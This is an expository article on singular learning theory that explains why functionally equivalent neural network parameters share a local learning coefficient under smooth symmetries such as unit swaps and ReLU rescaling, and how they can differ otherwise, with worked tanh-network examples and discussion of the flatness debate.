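# Functionally identical network parameters with different local learning coefficients

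## What do "the same function" and "local learning coefficient" mean?

The local learning coefficient measures, for one setting of a neural network's weights, how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings around it shrinks as the tolerated loss goes down. A low value means that many neighbouring settings do almost as well, and researchers commonly read it as a sign that the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests. The idea comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which different parameters can give identical predictions. Sumio Watanabe built that theory with tools from algebraic geometry and surveyed it in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022). His original coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; published in the AISTATS proceedings in 2025) adapted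 it to the region around a single trained network's weights.

Neural networks belong to this class of models because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. If any two settings of the weights with the same behaviour also had the same coefficient, one could speak of the complexity of the function without referring to the weights. Asking whether this holds requires exact definitions of "the same function" and "local learning coefficient".

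### Parameters, functions and fibres

A small network is enough to fix the vocabulary. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works with one input x, a single layer of h hidden units and one output:

f_w(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h)

Hidden unit i multiplies the input by its incoming weight b_i, adds its bias c_i and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The network's output is the sum of these results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight a_i, plus an output bias d. Each of these numbers is usually called a parameter, but in singular learning theory "a parameter" means the list w of all 3h + 1 numbers, where h is the number of hidden units. With two hidden units, w is a point in a seven-dimensional parameter space.

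Every parameter w determines a function f_w, but several parameters may determine the same function. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call the map from w to f_w the parametrization map. The fibre of a function is the set of all parameters that this map sends to it. Two parameters in the same fibre are functionally equivalent.

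Fibres vary in size. Consider a network with one hidden unit, a tanh(bx + c) + d, and the function 2 tanh(3x + 1). Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a, b and c together leaves the function unchanged, so its fibre consists of two isolated points, (a, b, c, d) = (2, 3, 1, 0) and (−2, −3, −1, 0). The fibre of the constant function 5 contains a plane, because setting a = 0 and d = 5 produces that function whatever b and c are. Farrugia-Roberts notes that almost all parameters have a fibre of isolated points. The exceptions have hidden units that are idle or duplicate one another.

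Farrugia-Roberts counts two parameters as implementing the same function only if their outputs are equal at every real number x. Learning theory uses a weaker standard, because a loss is an average over the inputs that actually occur. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, requires a match with the truth only for almost every value that the true distribution produces. By this standard, two parameters are functionally equivalent when their outputs agree on almost every input from the data distribution, however much they differ elsewhere.

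Suppose the data contain only the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The functions tanh(x) and 0.79 tanh(2x), where 0.79 is tanh(1)/tanh(2) rounded, then agree on all the data, but at x = 2 they give 0.96 and 0.79. If the inputs instead fill an interval, however short, tanh networks that agree on the data must agree everywhere, because they are analytic (each equals its own Taylor series near every point). Networks built from the ReLU unit, which computes max(0, z), can agree on an interval and still differ elsewhere. For example, max(0, x) and max(0, x) + max(0, −x) are identical on positive inputs, but at x = −1 they give 0 and 1.

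### Excess loss and the volume law

The coefficient is a property of the loss near w. Write K(w) for the excess loss, which is the expected loss at w minus the lowest expected loss that any parameter achieves. If the model can represent the truth exactly, and the loss is the usual negative log-likelihood, K(w) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a network that predicts a number observed with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the divergence takes a very concrete form:

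K(w) = (1/2σ²) × the average over inputs of (f_w(x) − f₀(x))²

where f₀ is the true function. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, derives the corresponding formula for networks with polynomial activations, where K is again proportional to the squared distance between two functions.

In this setting K is zero exactly on the fibre of f₀ and positive everywhere else, so the fibre is the set of parameters that minimise the loss. This description fails when the network cannot reach the truth or has not finished training. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that away from the optimum two parameters can have equal loss and still compute different functions, because different errors on individual inputs can give the same average. They propose using a "behavioral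 loss", the mean squared difference between a candidate network's outputs and those of the trained network, which is zero only if the two match on the whole dataset. In effect, the trained network's function replaces the truth, so one can study the fibre of any function a network has learned.

Now take a parameter w and a small ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss than w. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds the loss at w by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) goes to zero too or, if K vanishes throughout the ball, stays put. Leaving that trivial case aside, Lau and colleagues define the coefficient through the way V(ε) shrinks:

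V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ = λ(w) is the local learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number m = m(w) ≥ 1 is the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears, leaving a power law. The constant c depends on the size of the ball and the units of the weights, but λ and m do not.

Three two-dimensional losses show what the exponent measures. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples replace the ball with a square where x and y are between −1 and 1, which has area 4.

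| Excess loss K | Area V(ε) where K < ε | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 | 1 |
| x² (y free) | 4ε^(1/2) | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 0.76 | 0.080 | 1/4 |

For x² + y², the good region is a disc of radius √ε. For K = x², it is a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full height of the square, because the loss doesn't depend on y. For K = x²y⁴, the condition K < ε means |x|y² < √ε. If |y| is below ε^(1/4), every x in the square satisfies this, which gives a horizontal band of area 4ε^(1/4). For larger |y|, x has to lie within √ε/y² of zero, and integrating over those y adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The result is a cross along the two axes, whose area shrinks slowly as ε decreases. Dividing ε by ten thousand leaves about a tenth of the cross's area, compared with a ten-thousandth of the disc's.

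The loss K = x²y² is an example with a logarithmic factor. The region where K ≤ ε has area 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The loss K = x² has the same λ, but at ε = 10⁻⁴ its region has area 0.04, compared with 0.22 for x²y².

Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient as an amount of information. One bit identifies which half of a region contains the good parameters, so singling out a set of volume V(ε) inside the ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/volume of the ball) bits. Halving the tolerance from ε to ε/2 therefore takes log₂(V(ε)/V(ε/2)) extra bits, which is close to λ for small ε. Each halving takes one bit for the disc, half a bit for the strip and about a quarter of a bit for the cross of x²y⁴. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines λ as the limit of this number of extra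 bits. A multiplicity above 1 slows the approach to the limit. For x²y², where the limit is 0.5, a halving takes 0.41 bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

Statisticians care about λ because it measures a model's complexity where classical theory would use the number of parameters. A model is regular when a unique parameter fits the truth and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it. With d weights, the good region is then an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Watanabe shows that for singular models, the expected prediction error of Bayesian learning on n data points exceeds its minimum by about λ/n, and that the penalty for complexity is λ log n when models are compared by how probable they make the data. For a regular model, λ is d/2 in both formulas, so 2λ can be thought of as an effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number.

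### Rules for finding the coefficient

Nobody computes volumes from scratch for a network of any size. A handful of rules does most of the work, and Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves general versions of them. (Readers who consult Lin should know that the "threshold" defined there for a list of functions is twice the λ of the sum of their squares.)

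If the loss depends on one variable, K = s^(2a), then the values of s with K < ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2a)), and the variable contributes 1/(2a) to the local learning coefficient. A quadratic direction therefore contributes one half and a quartic one contributes one quarter. A free direction, which does not affect the loss, multiplies the volume by a constant, so it contributes 0.

When K is a sum of nonnegative terms in separate variables, such as K = f(x) + g(y), their coefficients add. If f and g are both below ε/2, the sum is below ε, and if the sum is below ε, so are both f and g. The volume for K therefore lies between two products of the separate volumes, and multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents. For example, the loss s² + t⁴, with a third variable u left free, has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the most familiar special case, in which a network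 has N weights and N_free independent free directions, and the loss is quadratic in all the others, so λ = ½(N − N_free).

Losses within constant factors of each other share both λ and m. If K₂ lies between c₁K₁ and c₂K₁ near w, for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then replacing one loss with the other only rescales the tolerance ε, which doesn't change the exponent. We can therefore keep only the leading behaviour of K when computing the coefficient. But the coefficient is a limit as ε goes to zero, so it may not describe how the volume scales at larger tolerances. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²s² + s⁴ with a very small c. The quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, so λ = 1/2. At tolerances well above c⁴, however, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/4), as though the coefficient were 1/4.

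Unlike a sum, a product of powers in separate variables has the smallest of its factors' exponents. In x²y⁴, for example, the exponents are 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for y⁴, so the product's exponent is 1/4. If several factors tie for the smallest exponent, the multiplicity m is the number of tied factors, so x²y² has m = 2. Intuitively, a product is small as soon as any one factor is small, so the factor that is small over the largest region supplies most of the volume.

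These rules apply to any analytic loss because, by Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, suitable changes of variables turn the loss, piece by piece, into a product of powers. The changes of variables also stretch volumes. With the stretching included, a variable u that enters the loss as u^(2k) and the volume element as |u|^h has the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). For the disc, substituting y = xv turns x² + y² into x²(1 + v²) and the area element into |x| dx dv. The factor 1 + v² stays between positive constants on any bounded range of v, so the exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. The formula also shows why λ is rational, since h and k are whole numbers.

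A network example puts the rules together. Let f_w(x) = a tanh(bx), let the truth be tanh(x), and look at w = (1, 1). Writing a = 1 + s and b = 1 + t, a small move changes the function, to first order, by

s tanh(x) + t x(1 − tanh²(x))

If the inputs fill an interval, neither of the two functions in this expression is a multiple of the other. The mean square of the sum is then positive unless s and t are both zero, so K lies within constant factors of s² + t², and λ = 1. If the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the loss depends on w only through a tanh(b) and is proportional to (a tanh(b) − tanh(1))². One combination of a and b enters quadratically and another is free, so λ = 1/2. The parameter and the formula for the function are the same in both cases. Lau and colleagues stress this dependence on the data distribution as a difference from the regular case, where the exponent is d/2 whatever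 the data.

### Why the ball has to be small

The word "local" refers to the ball, whose size can change the coefficient. The earlier example, K = x²y⁴, vanishes along both axes. Within a distance of 0.1 of the point (0, 0.3), the factor y⁴ stays between 0.0016 and 0.0256. Constant factors don't affect the coefficient, so the loss behaves like x² and the coefficient is 1/2. A ball of radius 0.4 also contains part of the x-axis, where the loss rises only as the fourth power of y. The volume near that part shrinks like ε^(1/4), so it makes up most of the total when ε is small. The larger ball therefore gives 1/4, which is the coefficient at points on the x-axis, not at (0, 0.3).

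Lin showed in general that the exponent of a region equals the smallest exponent at any point in it. Every point also has a neighbourhood small enough that shrinking it further doesn't change the exponent, and λ(w) is the exponent of such a neighbourhood of w. If w is on the edge of the permitted parameter region, the shape of the edge can affect the exponent, so the usual definitions keep w in the interior. If the ball around w grows to cover the whole parameter space, its exponent is Watanabe's original, global coefficient, which is the smallest local value among all optimal parameters.

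For their formula linking λ(w) to Bayesian learning, Lau and colleagues assume that no equally good parameter in the ball has a lower coefficient than w. This always holds if the ball is small enough. Any other minimiser P in the ball has a smaller ball around it that lies inside the first. The volume in the smaller ball cannot exceed the volume in the first, so λ(P) cannot be less than λ(w). The coefficient can therefore drop suddenly at special points along the set of minimisers, as it does at the origin on the y-axis for x²y⁴, but it can never jump up at an isolated point.

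Two parameters w and w′ in the same fibre have identical outputs on the data, so K is zero at both. But λ(w) and λ(w′) depend on K throughout a small ball around each parameter. In the tanh example, λ followed from s tanh(x) + t x(1 − tanh²(x)), which describes what neighbouring parameters compute, and could not have been derived from the function at w alone. The neighbours of w′ may compute a different range of functions from the neighbours of w, and may approach the shared function at a different rate. The open question is when agreement at w and w′ forces the loss to behave alike around them.

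## Why do permuted or rescaled networks share a coefficient?

Two parameters with the same function must share a coefficient if an invertible change of variables matches each parameter near one with a parameter near the other that computes the same function. Swapping two hidden units is the simplest case. Any small adjustment to the original network has a counterpart in the swapped network that produces the same function, and therefore the same loss, so the region of good parameters around one network is a copy of the region around the other. Rescaling a ReLU unit also stretches the region, but only by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent.

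### The exact symmetries

An exact symmetry is a smooth map φ, with a smooth inverse, from a neighbourhood of w to a neighbourhood of φ(w) that satisfies f_φ(u) = f_u for every u in the first neighbourhood. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such maps under a stricter definition, which requires the output to stay the same at every parameter and on every input. The local definition is enough here because the coefficient depends only on the data and the network's behaviour at parameters near w.

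For a network with one hidden layer, where unit i has outgoing weight a_i, incoming weight b_i and bias c_i, three symmetries matter most:

| Symmetry | Effect on the weights | Volume factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging hidden units 1 and 2 | (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₂, c₂) trade places | 1 |
| Flipping a tanh unit's signs | (a, b, c) → (−a, −b, −c) | 1 |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit, with α > 0 | (a, b, c) → (a/α, αb, αc) | α |

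Exchanging units works for any activation function they share, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. The flip works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Rescaling works because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) when α is positive, so the factor α in the unit's output cancels the 1/α in its outgoing weight.

The last column gives the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which a map scales small volumes. For the rescaling, the matrix of partial derivatives is diagonal with entries 1/α, α and α, so its determinant is α. With α = 10, a small box of parameters maps to one with ten times the volume. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same map for units with several inputs and outputs. For a unit with n incoming weights, a bias and k outgoing weights, the factor is α^(n+1−k).

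Exchanges and flips produce separate copies of a parameter. A tanh network with h distinct, active units has 2^h × h! copies, which is 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten. Rescaling produces a continuous curve of equivalent parameters, and each ReLU unit has its own α. A ReLU network with h units and 3h + 1 weights therefore has at least h directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's function, provided no unit has all its weights at zero. The loss rises at most quadratically in the other 2h + 1 directions, so λ is at most (2h + 1)/2, compared with (3h + 1)/2 for a regular model of the same size.

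Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a larger symmetry. An attention head compares positions in a text using the product of a query matrix W_Q and the transpose of a key matrix W_K. Zhao and colleagues explain that replacing W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ, for any invertible matrix g, leaves this product unchanged. The volume factor is 1 because the changes in volume from g⁻¹ and gᵀ cancel. If g is a 64 × 64 matrix and W_Q and W_K have full rank, this symmetry gives 4,096 free directions.

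### The proof

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient is the same at w and φ(w). Their argument has four steps.

1. *The losses match.* Since u and φ(u) compute the same function, K(φ(u)) = K(u) for every u in a neighbourhood U of w. The map φ therefore carries the part of U where K < ε exactly onto the part of φ(U) where K < ε.

2. *The volumes are related by an integral.* Let V(ε) be the volume of the first set and V′(ε) the volume of the second. By the change-of-variables formula, V′(ε) is the integral of |det Dφ(u)| over the first set, where Dφ(u) is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ at u.

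3. *The volume factor is bounded.* Because φ has a smooth inverse, the determinant is never zero. It is also continuous, so on a closed ball around w its absolute value has a smallest value c₁ > 0 and a largest value c₂. Hence c₁V(ε) ≤ V′(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

4. *The exponents agree.* If V′ followed the volume law with a different λ or m, the ratio V′(ε)/V(ε) would go to zero or infinity as ε shrinks. The third step rules this out.

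Lau and colleagues state the bound in the third step for the whole open neighbourhood U, where it can fail. For example, the map u → u² is smooth and has a smooth inverse for u between 0 and 1, but its derivative 2u gets arbitrarily close to zero. Shrinking U to a closed ball inside it fixes this and doesn't change the coefficient, because the coefficient is local.

The coefficient at φ(w) is defined using a ball around φ(w), but φ usually turns a ball around w into some other shape. However, the image of a small ball around w contains a smaller ball around φ(w) and fits inside a larger one. If all these regions are small enough, both balls around φ(w) have the same λ and m. The image has a volume between theirs, so the image has the same λ and m too.

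The proof doesn't depend on the form of K, so it applies to complicated singular losses as well as quadratic ones. It does require φ to preserve the loss throughout a neighbourhood. Without that condition, it would show that any two parameters have the same coefficient, because a translation takes one to the other and is smooth and invertible. For example, exchanging x and y takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), but it changes the earlier loss x²y⁴ into y²x⁴, and the coefficient of x²y⁴ is 1/2 at the first point and 1/4 at the second.

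The functions only need to be equal on the data. In the earlier example with inputs −1, 0 and 1, the map (a, b) → (a tanh(b)/tanh(2b), 2b) takes tanh(x) to 0.79 tanh(2x). The map preserves a tanh(b), and therefore the loss, so (1, 1) and (0.79, 2) both have λ = 1/2.

The proof still holds if the function changes on the data, as long as the loss does not. In an example from self-supervised learning given by Zhao and colleagues, the loss of a linear network Wx depends only on inner products between its outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss, so the coefficient stays the same. Equal coefficients are therefore no evidence that two parameters compute the same function.

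### A worked example

The network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. If the true function is f₀(x) = x, the excess loss is K = (ab − 1)² up to a constant factor. A ReLU unit a max(0, bx) has the same loss, up to another constant factor, as long as b is positive. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) uses this two-weight linear network to illustrate rescaling. The loss is minimized along the hyperbola ab = 1, and rescaling with α = 0.1 moves the parameter along this curve from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

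At a point on the valley floor, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of K) has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). Its determinant is 4a²b² − 4 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The other is the sum of the diagonal entries, 2(a² + b²). We can find λ by changing coordinates to u = ab and v = a, a change that is smooth and invertible wherever a is nonzero. The loss becomes (u − 1)², which is quadratic in u and doesn't depend on v, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on the valley floor.

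| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero Hessian eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Area where K < 10⁻⁶, in a disc of radius 0.05 | 0.000141 | 0.000020 |
| Area where K < 10⁻⁸, in the same disc | 0.0000141 | 0.0000020 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The good region is a strip of width 2√ε/√(a² + b²), about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). At both points, dividing ε by 100 divides the area by ten, so the exponent is 1/2. Singling out the good parameters within the disc takes about 2.8 more bits at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), for any tolerance ε.

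The areas differ even though the rescaling, with no bias, has a volume factor of (1/α) × α = 1. This is because the rescaling turns the disc around (1, 1) into an ellipse around (10, 0.1), ten times as long in one direction and a tenth as long in the other. The ellipse contains exactly as much good area as the original disc, but a disc of radius 0.05 around (10, 0.1) is a different region and contains a shorter stretch of the valley than the ellipse does.

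The constant c in the volume law and the volume at a fixed tolerance can therefore differ between equivalent parameters. Rescaling also changes distances, so adding 0.1 to b raises the loss from 0 to 0.01 at (1, 1), but from 0 to 1 at (10, 0.1). If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each weight, the average loss is about 0.0002 at the first point and 0.01 at the second. Predicting how much a network's loss will rise when its weights are rounded requires these quantities, which can't be calculated from λ alone.

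### The flatness objection

Rescaling can change flatness, an older measure of a minimum's geometry. Researchers had conjectured that flat minima, surrounded by a wide region of similar loss, generalise better (perform better on new data) than sharp ones, reasoning that weights in a flat region need less precision, and hence less information, to describe. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that one can change the flatness of a ReLU network at will without changing its function.

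Their construction multiplies all the weights of one layer by α and divides those of the next by α. This multiplies the Hessian on both sides by a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into a functionally equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once.

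Another measure, ε-sharpness, uses the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until the network with that layer set to zero is within this distance. That network's output doesn't depend on its input, so the measured sharpness is high, even though the rescaled network predicts exactly as well as the original.

They also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value, a measure close to V(ε). This volume is infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with nonzero weight matrices, so it cannot distinguish between them. In the two-weight example, the part of the valley between a = 1 and a = A has area 2√ε × ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it depends only on the volume inside a small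 ball, and it avoids the other problems because it ignores constant factors.

Dinh and colleagues also made an argument based on rewriting the model in new variables. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish this from symmetry. A symmetry moves a parameter within one parameter space and keeps the same loss function, while a reparametrization replaces the space and expresses the loss in new coordinates. The proof above covers both, since φ can map to a different space, but only if φ and its inverse are smooth.

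One family of reparametrizations from Dinh and colleagues shows why smoothness matters. In one dimension, it is η = t(t² + p)^q, where t is the distance from a minimum, p ≥ 0 and q > −1/2. When p is positive, the map and its inverse are smooth. The loss K = t² has a different curvature in η, but λ is still 1/2. When p = 0 and q = −1/3, η is the cube root of t, which is not smooth at zero. The loss becomes η⁶ and λ drops to 1/6.

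The coefficient returns to its old value if we carry the original measure of volume over to the new variable. Since t = η³, a small length dt equals 3η² dη, and the rule (h + 1)/(2k) gives (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for flatness. The determinant of the Hessian depends on the coordinates, but it becomes invariant if we first multiply the Hessian by the inverse of the metric, the matrix that defines distances in parameter space, and transform both the Hessian and the metric correctly.

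Much of the research since 2017 has looked for sharpness measures that are invariant by design. *Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows larger disturbances to larger weights. In the two-weight example, the disturbed weights are a(1 + s) and b(1 + t), with s² + t² at most ρ². On the valley floor the loss is then ((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², whatever a and b are. For small ρ its maximum is about 2ρ² at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), whereas ordinary sharpness is about 2ρ² and 100ρ², respectively.

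Each invariant measure covers only certain symmetries. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) criticized the scale-invariant measures of the time for handling the rescaling of whole layers but not of single units. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) offers a measure that is invariant under both. Da Silva and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness still doesn't account for the matrix symmetry of attention heads, and correct for this by treating all parameters related by a symmetry as a single point. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead uses Fisher information to measure distance by how much the model's predictions change. Kristiadi and colleagues caution that the Fisher matrix is singular in networks with more weights than they need, so it has to be modified to be a valid metric there.

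A different response is to choose a representative from each set of equivalent parameters. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that one can compute the flattest minimum under rescaling for some simple models. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalue 2(a² + b²) is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 4. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights, because rescalings that lower one often raise the other. In the two-weight example, however, the eigenvalue is twice the squared size of the weights, so both are lowest at the same two points.

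*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the difficulty still frequently affects comparisons between models trained with different optimizers. Using invariant measures has not settled whether flatness predicts generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalisation in modern settings. Da Silva and colleagues found stronger correlations after correcting for the attention symmetry, but the signs were inconsistent. Among 72 image classifiers, the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance went from −0.41 to about −0.7, meaning that sharper models tended to generalise better. Among 35 language models, it went from 0.06 to 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the metric, meaning that flatter models tended to generalise better.

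*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for a measure meant to track generalisation. The same standard applies to λ. Its invariance answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues, but its connection to prediction error rests on Watanabe's theorems about Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether that connection extends to other kinds of training.

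### Conditions on the result

Bayesian learning weights volumes by a prior, a density over parameters that expresses how plausible each one is before seeing the data. A smooth prior that is positive at both w and φ(w) multiplies nearby volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, so it affects neither coefficient. A prior that vanishes at one of the points can change the coefficient there. For example, if K = s² and the prior is proportional to s², the weighted volume shrinks like ε^(3/2), and λ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

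Even a positive prior can assign very different densities to equivalent parameters. A Gaussian prior with unit variance is about 2 × 10²¹ times denser at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1). Lowering λ by 1/2 multiplies the posterior probability of a region by about √n for n data points, so it would take more than 10⁴² data points to offset that difference in density. The shared coefficient describes how the probability near each parameter changes as data accumulate, but it reveals little about which region has the higher posterior probability at a realistic sample size.

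The coefficients can also differ when one of the parameters lies on the edge of the permitted region. Suppose that the network f(x) = abx allows only weights with a + b ≤ 2. Changing both signs takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and preserves the function. But the line a + b = 2 touches the valley at (1, 1) and excludes most of the good parameters nearby. The remaining area shrinks like ε^(3/4), so λ is 3/4 at (1, 1), while it is still 1/2 at (−1, −1), which is well inside the region.

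Finally, α must be positive and finite. Every such value gives the same λ, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports stable estimates over eight orders of magnitude when the sampling steps are suitably adjusted. But rescaling cannot turn a zero weight into a nonzero one, since a/α is zero only if a is. Tanh units with (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both contribute nothing to the output. Exchanges and flips connect all equivalent parameters of a tanh network without idle or duplicated units, but they cannot turn one of these idle units into the other, so the proof gives no reason to expect equal coefficients.

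## How can two parameters compute the same function and have different coefficients?

Two parameters can compute the same function while their neighbours compute different ones. The excess loss measures how far those neighbouring functions are from the shared one, so it can rise quickly around one parameter and slowly around the other. A network with a single weight w is enough to show this:

f_w(x) = w(w − 1)²x

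If the true function is zero, exactly two weights match it, w = 0 and w = 1. The excess loss K is proportional to the average squared output, and therefore to w²(w − 1)⁴. Near w = 0 the factor (w − 1)⁴ is close to 1, so K behaves like w² and λ = 1/2. Near w = 1 the factor w² is close to 1, so K behaves like (w − 1)⁴ and λ = 1/4.

The coefficients differ because the function changes faster near w = 0 than near w = 1. Moving w from 0 to 0.01 changes the slope of the line from 0 to about 0.01, but moving w from 1 to 1.01 changes it from 0 to only about 0.0001. Ignoring the constant factor in K, the weights near 0 with K below 10⁻⁸ form an interval of length 0.0002, compared with about 0.02 near 1. No exact symmetry connects the two points, because the slope takes both signs near w = 0 but is never negative near w = 1. For example, a weight close to 0 gives the function −0.005x, but no weight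 close to 1 does.

Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* also uses a one-weight loss with two zeros and a different coefficient at each. Carroll warns against estimating complexity by counting the directions in which the Hessian is nonzero. At w = 1 the second derivative of K is zero, so that count is zero even though the loss depends on w.

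We chose this polynomial to have two unequal zeros. Ordinary networks also have parameters that compute the same function but have different coefficients when they have more hidden units than the function needs.

### A tanh network with one unit too many

Suppose a network has two hidden units and no biases, f_w(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), and the true function is tanh(x). Suppose also that the input density is positive on some interval around zero. One unit can compute tanh(x), so the other is not needed.

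Farrugia-Roberts notes that there are essentially three ways to add a single spare unit to a tanh network without changing its function. The new unit can have a zero outgoing weight, it can be constant, or it can result from splitting an existing unit in two. In a network without biases, a constant unit has incoming weight zero and outputs zero. Apart from exchanges and sign flips, the fibre of tanh(x) therefore consists of three straight lines in the four-dimensional space of (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂):

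- (1, 1, 0, b₂) for any b₂, where the second unit is dead because its outgoing weight is zero
- (1, 1, a₂, 0) for any a₂, where the second unit is dead because its incoming weight is zero
- (t, 1, 1 − t, 1) for any t, where the units are duplicates and share the outgoing weight between them

The first two lines cross at (1, 1, 0, 0), and the first and third cross at (1, 1, 0, 1).

On the first two lines, the second unit is dead and the first computes the whole function. As in the earlier one-unit example, moving the first unit's weights to a₁ = 1 + s and b₁ = 1 + r changes the output, to first order, by a combination of two linearly independent functions. So s and r together contribute 1 to λ. The rest of λ depends on what the second unit can add to the output.

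Near (1, 1, 0, b₂), the second unit adds a₂ tanh(b₂x). If b₂ is not 0, 1 or −1, tanh(b₂x) is a third independent function, and K lies within constant factors of s² + r² + a₂². Small changes to b₂ don't affect this estimate, so b₂ is a free direction and λ = 3/2.

Near (1, 1, a₂, 0) with a₂ nonzero, b₂ is small, so tanh(b₂x) is close to b₂x and the second unit adds approximately a₂b₂x. Since a₂ stays away from zero, K behaves like s² + r² + b₂², and λ = 3/2 again, this time with a₂ as the free direction.

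At the crossing point (1, 1, 0, 0), the second unit still adds approximately a₂b₂x, but a₂ and b₂ are now both small, so K behaves like s² + r² + a₂²b₂². The term a₂²b₂² has exponent 1/2 and multiplicity 2, while s² and r² each have exponent 1/2 and multiplicity 1. The exponents add to give λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the logarithm from a₂²b₂² remains, so m = 2.

Duplicated units need one more step. Near (t, 1, 1 − t, 1), both incoming weights are close to 1, so we can expand both units around tanh(x), writing tanh′ and tanh″ for the first and second derivatives of tanh:

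f_w(x) − tanh(x) = u tanh(x) + v x tanh′(x) + ½ q x² tanh″(x) + …

The coefficients are

u = a₁ + a₂ − 1

v = a₁(b₁ − 1) + a₂(b₂ − 1)

q = a₁(b₁ − 1)² + a₂(b₂ − 1)²

Here u is the error in the total outgoing weight, and v is zero when the incoming weights, averaged in proportion to the outgoing weights, equal 1. The coefficient q is not independent of v. Writing δ = b₂ − b₁ for the gap between the incoming weights, a little algebra gives

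q = (v² + a₁a₂δ²)/(a₁ + a₂)

The later coefficients in the expansion are also combinations of v and a₁a₂δ². A rule in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) lets us discard them. Adding the square of a function to a sum of squares leaves the learning coefficient unchanged if that function is a combination of the functions already being squared, even when the multipliers vary with the weights. K therefore has the same learning coefficient as u² + v² + (a₁a₂δ²)².

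If t is neither 0 nor 1, the product a₁a₂ stays away from zero and K behaves like u² + v² + δ⁴. The fourth weight is free, since it only determines how the outgoing weight is split between the units. So λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

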